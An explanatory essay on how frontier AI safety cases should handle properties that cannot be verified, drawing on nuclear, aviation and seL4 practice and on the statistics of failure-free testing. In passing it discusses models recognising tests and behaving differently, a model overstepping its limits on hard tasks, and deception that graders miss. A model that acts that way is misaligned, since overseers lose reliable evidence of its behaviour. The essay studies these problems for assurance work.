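# How safety cases for frontier AI should treat properties that cannot be verified

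## Safety cases, verification and frontier AI: the background

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have started to plan their own. But no available test or proof can establish some of the claims that developers would most like to make about their models.

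Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads its users' email, runs programs for them and makes purchases. The company wants to claim that the model will not act against its users. Its testers give the model ten thousand simulated errands, and it behaves well in all of them. That is real evidence, but the range of possible errands is practically endless, and the model may have recognised some of the simulated ones as tests. Inspecting the software helps little, since nobody can identify the part that keeps the model from acting against its users.

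Concern about misalignment, which means roughly that a model pursues something its developers did not intend, is based partly on observed behaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had seen in its models over the previous six months. A developer can hardly leave claims about misalignment out of a safety case, because they are the ones users care about most. It has to word them to match what the evidence supports and say openly what the evidence does not cover.

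### What a safety case contains

A factory boiler makes a simpler example than an AI model. Its safety case, cut down to three lines, might read:

- Claim: the boiler will not burst in normal use at this factory.
- Argument: the vessel withstands twice the pressure at which its relief valve opens, and the valve lets steam out faster than the burner can make it.
- Evidence: a pressure test of the vessel, a flow test of the valve, and the burner's rated output.

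A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that argument and evidence must support. People tend to skip the argument. A pressure-test certificate, for example, records how one vessel performed on one day, and an argument is needed to explain why that bears on whether the boiler will burst next year. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find the argument missing from a published framework for AI cyber risk, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. The boiler's argument also relies on an unstated assumption that nobody will screw the relief valve shut. In engineering, an assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not itself establish.

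For AI models, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add objectives and scope to the argument and evidence in a safety case. Objectives define what "safe enough" means, and scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. They presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. A list of good practices the developer has followed is not enough, because the case has to be about outcomes.

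Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case. Its objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause such harm even if it tries, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside testers. The scope allows a margin for improvements that users and engineers may find after release. Once the model has used up that margin, the case expires and the developer must write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. That caution is sensible, because it takes many judgements to get from a set of capability tests to a figure like one in ten million.

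### Where the practice came from

In 1957 a reactor built to make plutonium caught fire at Windscale in the north of England. NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act, and its nuclear inspectorate, to that fire. The 1965 Act that followed is the usual starting point for safety cases. According to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the Act bars anyone from installing or operating certain nuclear installations without a licence, and the regulator (now ONR) may attach conditions. One standard condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, so engineers were probably writing something similar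 before the law required it.

Safety case regimes differ from an older style of regulation that prescribed specific precautions. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, quotes British rules of 1965 under which nobody could use a power press after its tools had been set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Such rules work when the machine is familiar and the inspectors are active, but they are less useful for a new kind of chemical plant, whose dangers their drafters may not have imagined. A committee under Lord Robens concluded in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the means open. Under a safety case regime, the operator therefore works out what could go wrong, decides on the controls and argues that they suffice, and a regulator with legal powers challenges the argument.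 Wilkinson notes that once the regulator accepts the case, it is an offence to run the plant in any other way.

Disasters prompted much of the later spread of safety cases. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of poison at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive and, in Britain, to compulsory safety reports for major chemical sites. Offshore oil followed only after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, note that the first would require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, listed military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that required explicit safety cases.

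Computers changed the form of the safety case. In the late 1970s, British engineers were preparing a case for an American reactor design that used computers for safety functions, including emergency shutdown. They found no good way to fit software into their usual narrative style, so they demanded an explicit argument linking the evidence to the goals. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard turned that idea into a method with its own diagrams.

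It is hard to show that safety cases make anything safer. Wilkinson gives some encouraging examples. One oil company, while writing its safety case, noticed that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and it spent about £6 million fixing this. But Habli and colleagues, who work in the field themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Researchers have done very little work on whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

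In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the case called the aircraft safe but left 40 per cent of the risks open or badly handled. They included the one that destroyed it, which was fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe in a bay with no fire suppression. He endorsed a suggestion from two York researchers that a case should argue that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe, and should identify where controls fall short. An author who sets out to prove a system safe tends to conclude that it is safe. In *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, the regulator ONR includes an appendix on the Nimrod and expects a case to identify its own weaknesses and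 areas of uncertainty. The oldest users of safety cases therefore already expect authors to write down what the evidence fails to show.

### Verification, validation, proof and testing

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification is the right one for the real world. People often confuse the two, but a system can pass one and fail the other.

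The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are the standard example of accidents caused by a faulty specification. A flight-control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor reported that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply. In both crashes the sensor was wrong. The software worked as specified, but the specification let one bad sensor trigger the function. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat the crashes as an extreme case of a general pattern. According to them, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and investigators have traced all the accidents that stem from system design to wrong or incomplete requirements. This record is all the more striking because aviation verifies its software by fairly plain means, mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing. If they are right, even a perfect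 proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented any of the accidents that stemmed from system design.

Testing and proof are both ways to verify a system. A test runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the results. A small function that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine checking a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all. A proof can cover every pair in a few lines. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the function returns the first; otherwise, it returns the second. In formal verification, engineers write the specification in mathematical form and have a computer check the proof.

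A proof of this kind holds only for its specification and under its assumptions. It would still hold if the designers had actually wanted the smaller number, and it does not protect against a faulty chip. Testing has gaps, but it runs the real program on real hardware and sometimes reveals a problem that no one had thought to cover in the specification.

### Why a frontier model differs from ordinary software

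A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest existing level of capability. That threshold rises as models improve, and lawmakers have begun to write their own definitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses a California statute's definition of a frontier model and also covers what the European Union's AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk.

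In ordinary software, a programmer writes particular lines of code to meet a particular requirement. If a bank requires its cash machines to refuse withdrawals above the customer's balance, the program contains code that compares the two amounts, and an auditor can find, read and test that code. Developers of critical software keep records that link each requirement to the code that meets it and to the tests that check that code.

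A frontier model also runs on ordinary code, but that code mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. The model's behaviour comes from those numbers, perhaps a trillion of them, which an automatic training process adjusted gradually until the model's outputs scored well. No line of code corresponds to "do not act against the user". A team could prove that the program multiplies its tables correctly without learning whether the model will deceive anyone. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes of an intellect that its makers do not fully understand. Pachocki also writes in the essay that modern AI is "grown more than designed", a phrase that The AI Downside quotes in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026).

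Both verification and validation are difficult in a safety case for frontier AI. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that verification depends largely on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance, which is seldom possible when the behaviour is learned. Validation is difficult because a general-purpose model goes into thousands of products its developer has never seen. The developer therefore cannot describe the setting or list the hazards, and much of that work falls to whoever builds the product. The wording of the claim is a further problem, because reasonable people would disagree about whether a model that refuses a dangerous request, or reports a crime, has acted "against its users".

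Developers know they lag behind the older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

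Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to their record in other industries, and that this justification fails if they adopt the name without the methods. AI researchers often argue for safety only once the model is finished, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development. The criticism is fair, but it leaves open which of the older methods can work for a system whose makers do not fully understand it.

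### Two practices for comparison

The seL4 kernel is the core of an operating system, the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its code, written in C, meets a formal specification. Its developers publish the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly.

Certification of aircraft software relies mainly on developers following planned activities to find and correct errors. The requirements are stricter when a failure could cause more harm. Developers give the authorities a summary of what they did, including the known problems still open at certification. Bishop and Bloomfield count that summary as an equivalent of a safety case.

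Both practices involve making strong claims about software and writing down what those claims leave out. The developer of the email assistant needs to learn to do the same. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote the software line by line in both cases, and neither practice has had to deal with software that might detect that it is being tested.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, because the hazards lie in the world around the software. An autopilot, for example, is dangerous only when it controls an airplane. The same applies to AI models. An assistant that drafts letters and one that can transfer money out of a bank account may run on the same model weights, but a good safety case for the first gives almost no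 support to a safety case for the second.

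## What makes a property impossible to verify

Engineers may call a property impossible to verify for any of four reasons: nobody can state it precisely, it is precise but the mathematical model behind the proof leaves it out, checking it would take too long, or it depends on the physical world or the future, which a proof cannot cover. Better methods help a lot with some of these problems and hardly at all with others.

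### Four obstacles

Vague requirements occur even in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss replacing a computerised alarm that warns a plant operator of danger. The replacement must not make the plant riskier. If the new alarm misses fewer real dangers but gives more false warnings, whether the plant is safer depends on the display, the operators' training and how long they go on taking the alarm seriously. The developer of an email assistant has the same problem with the requirement "does not act against its users". Even "failure" can be defined in several ways. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the ratios between models' failure rates changed with the definition, because the broader definitions counted things like gibberish. Developers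 can substitute a precise property that they can test, such as "never sends a payment that the user has not confirmed", but it leaves out part of what people wanted.

A precise property can still fall outside the model that a proof uses. The proof that the seL4 kernel keeps secrets from leaking between programs does not cover leaks through timing, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Similarly, researchers can prove that slight changes to the pixels will not change some image classifiers' answers, but the proofs typically treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a computer that rounds down calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0 instead of 1. An attacker could exploit such errors to get a badly behaved network through verification, according to *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).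 To narrow this kind of gap, verifiers can model the rounding, or developers can switch to networks whose coarser, quantized numbers avoid it.

Other checks are well defined but would take too long, such as testing a function that picks the larger of two 32-bit numbers on every possible pair. A short proof can replace that test, but a frontier model has no such proof. A 100-word email drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, and an assistant that reads email has to handle whichever one arrives. Better methods help most with this kind of check, since faster machines and better sampling both reduce the time it takes.

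Claims that depend on the physical world or the future cannot be proved. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in the memory of a computer even if its code has been proved correct. Engineers can measure how often that happens and add memory that corrects errors, but they cannot prove that it won't happen. Similarly, no one can prove today how the email assistant will behave next year with a payment service that does not exist yet. The assistant's developer can reduce the risk by watching for trouble, restricting the assistant's use or withdrawing it, but these measures do not verify the claim.

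### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose the assistant has a fixed probability p of failing on each errand, and the errands are independent. It gets through one errand with probability 1 − p, and through n errands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers see no failures and want to know how large p could still be. By convention they rule out any p that would have produced a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

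(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is very nearly 1 − 3/n for large n. The upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and applies it to tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the upper bound is 0.57 per cent, or one in 174. The "95 per cent" usually attached to such a bound means that if the true rate were above the bound, the test would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of producing no harmful answer. The probability that the true rate is below the bound may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

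For a system that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, which is aviation's figure for catastrophic failures, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one unit and 340 years on a thousand units running in parallel. The target is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation that Littlewood and Strigini cite.

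AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but they also have far more users. Ten thousand clean test episodes give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures a day, though the true number may well be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million clean episodes.

Published results often leave out the number of test runs, which is needed to judge how much a result of zero failures shows. OpenAI tested whether a model oversteps its limits when it faces a hard or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is clearly an improvement, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 6 per cent after 50 runs without a failure, and 0.006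 per cent after 50,000. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Tests with no failures are still good evidence about common failures. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to lower the bound on the failure rate to 1 per cent. Lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 prompts, and a model that failed at that rate would show no failures in a 520-prompt test 59 per cent of the time.

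### The argument of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing cannot show software to be reliable enough for the most critical uses. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one unit would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 units would take 114 years, and one failure would still be too small a sample to estimate the failure rate well.

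Engineers had hoped to get round this by extrapolation. They fit a curve to a program's improvement as testers find bugs and programmers fix them, then use the curve to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, removing six bugs cut the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to under 0.001. But for a computer that reads its inputs ten times a second, the flight requirement is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend held, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years.

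Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found first, leaving those that very rarely cause one. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

They also used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can change, to work out how much confidence a failure-free run justifies when there is no other information. After t hours without a failure, there is an even chance of getting through another t hours. An even chance of getting through a billion hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours first. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most critical level, yet acknowledges how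 hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Faster tests, track records and spare copies

Butler and Finelli concede that faster testing works for a slow system. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from over a million years to about 16 months. But a flight-control computer takes ten inputs a second or more, so tests at that speed would save no time. Slower systems usually do more work on each input, which makes each test take longer. Somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. Computing later became so cheap that Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that very extensive simulated testing was feasible. They wrote that the main doubt then concerns the test equipment and whatever judges the answers.

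*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) shows how to measure reliability with fewer tests when a model's failures cluster on certain inputs. On one template for school arithmetic problems, 82 per cent of a model's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By sampling mostly from inputs where failures were common and correcting for the bias this introduced, the researchers matched the precision of plain sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs.

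Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model given extra training to stop it writing insecure code. They reverse the effect of that training until insecure code is common, measure the rate there, and extrapolate back down to estimate the rate before the reversal. Each measurement used about 1,000 labelled runs. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rate from brute-force sampling, and some of those rates were below one in 10,000. The worst estimate was about eight times too low.

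These are real savings, but both teams could check their methods only where ordinary sampling also finds failures. Kim and colleagues left out cases with too few failures to support an estimate, and every target that Reichherzer and colleagues used had at least five failures in the direct count. Extrapolating to one in a billion would go far beyond that. Butler and Finelli had already warned that a reliability model may be accurate in the moderate range and wrong in the extreme one, and that no experiment could reveal the error. Testers must also know what a failure looks like. Nobody has a program that detects a hidden goal, although a simple one can detect an insecure comparison of two secret tokens.

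Developers can also point to a careful process and a good record, but these give only limited support to a claim of very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has produced an ultra-reliable product n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this assumes that somebody has established the reliability of the first ten, and that the eleventh is the same kind of product. A strong prior belief can make up the difference, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of their examples, a person who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins. A new frontier model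 may differ from its predecessors in exactly the abilities that matter, so its developer has weak grounds for such a strong belief.

Spare copies protect hardware well, and engineers tried the same idea on software. Separate teams write three versions of a program, and the system takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

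Testing cannot justify the assumption either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse versions make a system more reliable, but find it very difficult to say by how much. The same uncertainty affects any scheme where one AI model checks another, especially if both were trained on much the same text.

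Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some evidence, such as a proof, is better used to argue that a program has no faults. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of that can put the chance that the program will ever fail at no more than 1 per cent, however long it runs. This could suit a short program with a narrow job. It is hard to see how it would help with a frontier model, which routinely makes mistakes.

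A designer can also require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free trials, a manageable number, would support that figure. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety equipment. Some readers took figures like this as a general limit on what anyone can show, but Littlewood and Strigini later objected that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

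### The premises behind 3/n

The bound assumes independent trials, but AI tests often aren't independent. Testers may write a few hundred scenarios and vary each one. A model that handles one variant will probably handle the others, so the extra variants add less information than independent trials would. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 clean episodes then count as about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and thinks it is a worse mistake to count an expert's hundred successive attacks, each building on the last, as more than one trial.

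The trials must also resemble real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This doesn't discredit the test sets, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. But if the email assistant fails only on errands in Welsh and the test contains none, no number of trials without a failure puts an upper limit on its failure rate in Welsh. Trials also don't represent real use if the model recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

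A third assumption is that the system stays the same. A bug fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. Suppose testers find one failure in 10,000 episodes and the developer retrains the model to remove it. Strictly speaking, they have no clean trials of the new model. The same applies when the developer rewrites the model's standing instructions or gives it a new tool, as AI developers often do. Most people would reasonably give the old results some credit, but the 3/n rule provides no way to decide how much.

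Graders record a failure as a success if they don't notice it. If they catch only a fraction d of the failures, the test limits p × d rather than the failure rate p, and the bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). If they catch one failure in ten, a bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 1,000, which allows up to 30,000 failures a day at 10 million daily uses. The premise that graders catch every failure should worry anyone testing for deception, because a skilful deception is one that graders miss. If they miss every deception, the test puts no bound on p.

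### Unverified, false and unlikely

An unverified claim may still be true. Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not quantify the reliability of life-critical software, but that does not mean any particular program is unreliable. In a smaller example from AI, Reichherzer and colleagues found that 2,000 completions typically showed no failures, whether or not the model had received the security training, so a sample of that size could not establish that the training made failures rarer. They needed a few hundred thousand completions to confirm that it did.

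The amount of evidence needed to refute a claim depends on its wording. A single unauthorised payment refutes "the assistant never makes unauthorised payments", but one such payment in 10,000 test errands does not refute "fewer than one errand in 1,000 leads to an unauthorised payment".

"Unlikely" is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and a test that finds no harmful answers may provide very little. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so half as often. Someone who starts with even odds between the two, and then sees 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, should move only to about 56 to 44 in favour of the safer one. A company with that result can truthfully report a bound of one in 174 on the rate of harmful answers. If it instead writes that they are "very unlikely", it is relying on something other than the test and should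 say what.

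## How seL4 states what its proof does not cover

The list of assumptions behind the seL4 proof has seven main entries and takes about ten minutes to read. The developers know that one of them is false, and they ask readers to trust their judgement on another. If an assumption fails, the loss to the user depends on what the proof shows when all of them hold.

### From security properties to machine code

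The proof is really a chain of proofs that connects four descriptions of the kernel:

- The security properties state what the kernel must guarantee. Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission. Confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without permission, and availability that it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources.
- The abstract specification describes, in formal logic, what the kernel does in response to every request.
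- The C code is what the programmers wrote.
- The binary code consists of the machine instructions that the processor runs.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, one proof shows that the specification enforces the security properties. Another shows that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more, which the developers call functional correctness. A third shows that the binary behaves like the C code.

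A program that asks to use a page of memory in seL4 needs a capability, a token that names an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. The specification describes the outcome in a few lines: the program gets the page if it has the right capability and an error otherwise. The C code produces the same outcome using pointers, packed bits and shortcuts for speed. The developers prove the code correct by showing that it never produces an outcome the specification rules out.

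Logicians call this relation refinement. If S, C and B are the sets of possible behaviours of the specification, the C code and the binary, then refinement means

B ⊆ C ⊆ S.

Anything true of every behaviour in S is therefore true of every behaviour in B. "No program writes to a page without a capability to write to it" is a claim about every behaviour, so proving it for the specification is enough. Klein, Murray and colleagues estimate in *Provable Security* that proving integrity from scratch would have taken at least 25 person-years, the time the functional correctness proof took. They proved it from the specification in under ten person-months.

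Code can correctly refine a specification and still lack some of the specification's properties. Suppose the specification lets the kernel answer a request with either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. Under the specification alone, an observer learns nothing about the bit from the answer. Code that always answers with the secret bit is still a correct refinement, because the specification allows every answer it gives, but it reveals the secret. Klein and colleagues warned that many common definitions of confidentiality have this weakness, so the developers had to use a definition that refinement preserves. Refinement also doesn't establish anything about running time, because the specification does not describe how long anything takes.

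The specification can also be wrong. When Klein and colleagues compared it with ordinary access control rules, they found two security violations in a kernel already proved functionally correct. In one, a program with read-only rights over a thread could gain the right to change it. The code did what the specification described. The developers simplified the kernel's interface and adapted the proof in less than a person-week.

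Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a similar gap that remained open in 2026. Programmers learn what each system call does from an English reference manual, but nobody has proved that the specification matches the manual's descriptions. Researchers who verified a small library that runs on seL4 had to assume this match. Sison reports that proofs for the first few cases are almost complete.

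### What the proof takes for granted

About 340 lines of the Arm version are hand-written assembly code, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel. If this code fails to save and restore some part of the processor's state, one program can disturb another. This happened with a register called PAR_EL1. Until version 16.0.0 (seL4 Foundation, *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*, 2026), a guest operating system could, with careful timing, overwrite the value another guest had left there. The fault affected verified configurations because the proof assumes that the switch between programs works correctly. The developers review the assembly code by hand and test it.

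The proof also leaves out how the kernel manages caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). A cache holds copies of recently used memory, and the TLB holds recently used address translations. If the kernel fails to clear an outdated translation, a program may still be able to access memory that now belongs to another program. The developers test this code heavily, but version 16.0.0 also fixed a critical fault in it that affected all earlier versions on 32-bit Arm without hypervisor mode. A program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system by making the kernel perform cache maintenance on a page no longer in use. In systems built with the project's two standard frameworks, ordinary components do not hold those capabilities.

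The proof assumes that the boot code, about 1,200 lines, sets up the kernel's first state correctly. Much of the proof is by induction. It relies on the first state satisfying certain conditions and shows that every later step preserves them. If the boot code mistakenly gives two programs access to the same page, one of these conditions is false from the start, and the proof doesn't show that it holds later. The developers review this code by hand. They proved an earlier version correct, so they could in principle remove this assumption.

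Network cards and disk controllers can write straight into memory, which is called direct memory access (DMA). The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave properly. If that assumption is false, a faulty driver could make a network card write its next packet over the kernel. The system's builder has to verify the drivers of these devices, or put a verified component in front of them to check their requests. Many processors have hardware that protects memory by restricting where devices can write, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified configurations take it into account, so the proof does not cover that protection.

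The entry on hardware is the broadest. The chip must be free of tampering, run within its operating conditions and behave as the formal model predicts. An overheated chip, for example, might get a permission check wrong. The kernel's developers cannot check this for a device someone else builds, so that builder has to rely on the manufacturer's testing and keep the chip cool.

### Virtual memory: a list that people must complete

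With virtual memory, each program uses its own set of addresses, and the hardware translates them into real locations. The kernel sets up these translations to isolate programs from each other and from itself, and the developers have fully verified this use of virtual memory. But the kernel's own reads and writes also go through translation. If the kernel's own translations changed while it was running, a write intended for a table of permissions could overwrite something else.

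The developers' model of how the kernel runs leaves out address translation and assumes that memory behaves in the standard way. To justify this assumption, they worked out which conditions would make it true and proved that the kernel meets them. The proof checker confirms each condition on their list, but it would still accept the proof if they had missed one. On seL4's page, the developers acknowledge that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

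According to the same page, virtual memory would not need to be on the list by the usual standards of formal verification. The developers included it because the assurance is lower here than elsewhere in the proof. Without the entry, a reader could assume that everything described as "proved" is equally well assured. The entry also shows outside experts where to look, and looking for a missing condition is a much smaller job than reviewing the kernel.

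### Side channels: an assumption known to be false

The confidentiality proof assumes that the formal hardware model includes every channel through which information could pass. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case." The model includes storage channels inside the kernel, where one program changes a stored value and another can observe the change, but it leaves out timing.

A timing channel can work through a cache that two programs share. The spy program fills the cache with its own data. The other program then runs and either accesses enough memory to push the spy's data out, which sends a 1, or does nothing, which sends a 0. When the spy runs again, it times its own reads. Slow reads mean 1 and fast reads mean 0. Neither program has accessed the other's memory. If they took turns a thousand times a second and passed one bit each turn, a 256-bit encryption key would leak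 in about a quarter of a second.

In logic, a conclusion that rests on a false assumption has no support. The confidentiality result is still useful because the developers can state a narrower one that does not need the false assumption. Three statements are involved:

- M: no secret leaks through any channel in the model.
- A: the model contains every channel.
- L: no secret leaks.

Given its assumptions, seL4's proof rules out every leak through the kernel's own stored data. Concluding that the system leaks nothing would also require assuming that no information leaks through timing, which is false. A designer who worries about leaks can therefore concentrate on timing. The proofs of integrity and functional correctness do not rely on the timing assumption either. A false assumption about the boot code would be far more damaging, because the proof would then guarantee nothing about the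 running system.

How well M protects a secret depends on what threatens it. M is good protection against a buggy program that might accidentally read another program's data, because such a program is unlikely to send out a key by timing. A determined attacker needs only one open channel, so closing all the others may only slow the attack down. Shortening M to "secrets do not leak" therefore misleads the users whose secrets are worth stealing.

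Attacks of this kind are practical. In 2018 researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, which exploit the way fast processors run instructions ahead of time and leave traces in the cache. Meltdown let ordinary programs on many chips read the kernel's memory. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) announced defences against both on x86 processors. Neither attack contradicted a theorem, because the verified x86 configuration has only a proof of functional correctness, which does not rule out such leaks.

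### How the list has changed

In *seL4*, an early article about the proof, the developers assumed that the compiler, which turns C code into machine instructions, was correct. This was a large assumption, since Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, got all 11 compilers they tested to produce wrong code without warning.

The developers removed the compiler from the list of assumptions without proving any compiler correct. An automatic tool compares the binary with the C code, so a mistake by the compiler would make the check fail. This adds some smaller assumptions, because two of the programs behind the tool give less assurance than Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker used for the rest of the chain, and the user must compile the kernel with suitable settings. It is also unclear exactly which platforms the check covers. An older version of the seL4 Foundation's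 assumptions page says it covers 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, but the list of verified configurations includes it for only one 32-bit Arm board.

Timing channels are proving much harder to remove. Klein and colleagues saw no good way to treat them formally. A research group at the University of New South Wales has since developed a set of mechanisms called time protection. If one program can change a part of the hardware and another can detect the change through timing, the kernel must either give each program its own share of that part or reset it between programs. After a reset, the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the reset may take longer when there is more to clear.

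The kernel can divide large caches, but it has to reset the small ones next to the processor core because they cannot be divided. Sison writes that the x86 and Arm chips the group examined had no instruction for resetting many of these parts, so some timing channels could not be closed. The researchers therefore turned to RISC-V, an open processor design that anyone may extend. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) introduced a RISC-V instruction, fence.t, which clears the vulnerable state and makes the switch between programs take the same time whatever ran before. Its designers tested the instruction with an experimental version of seL4.

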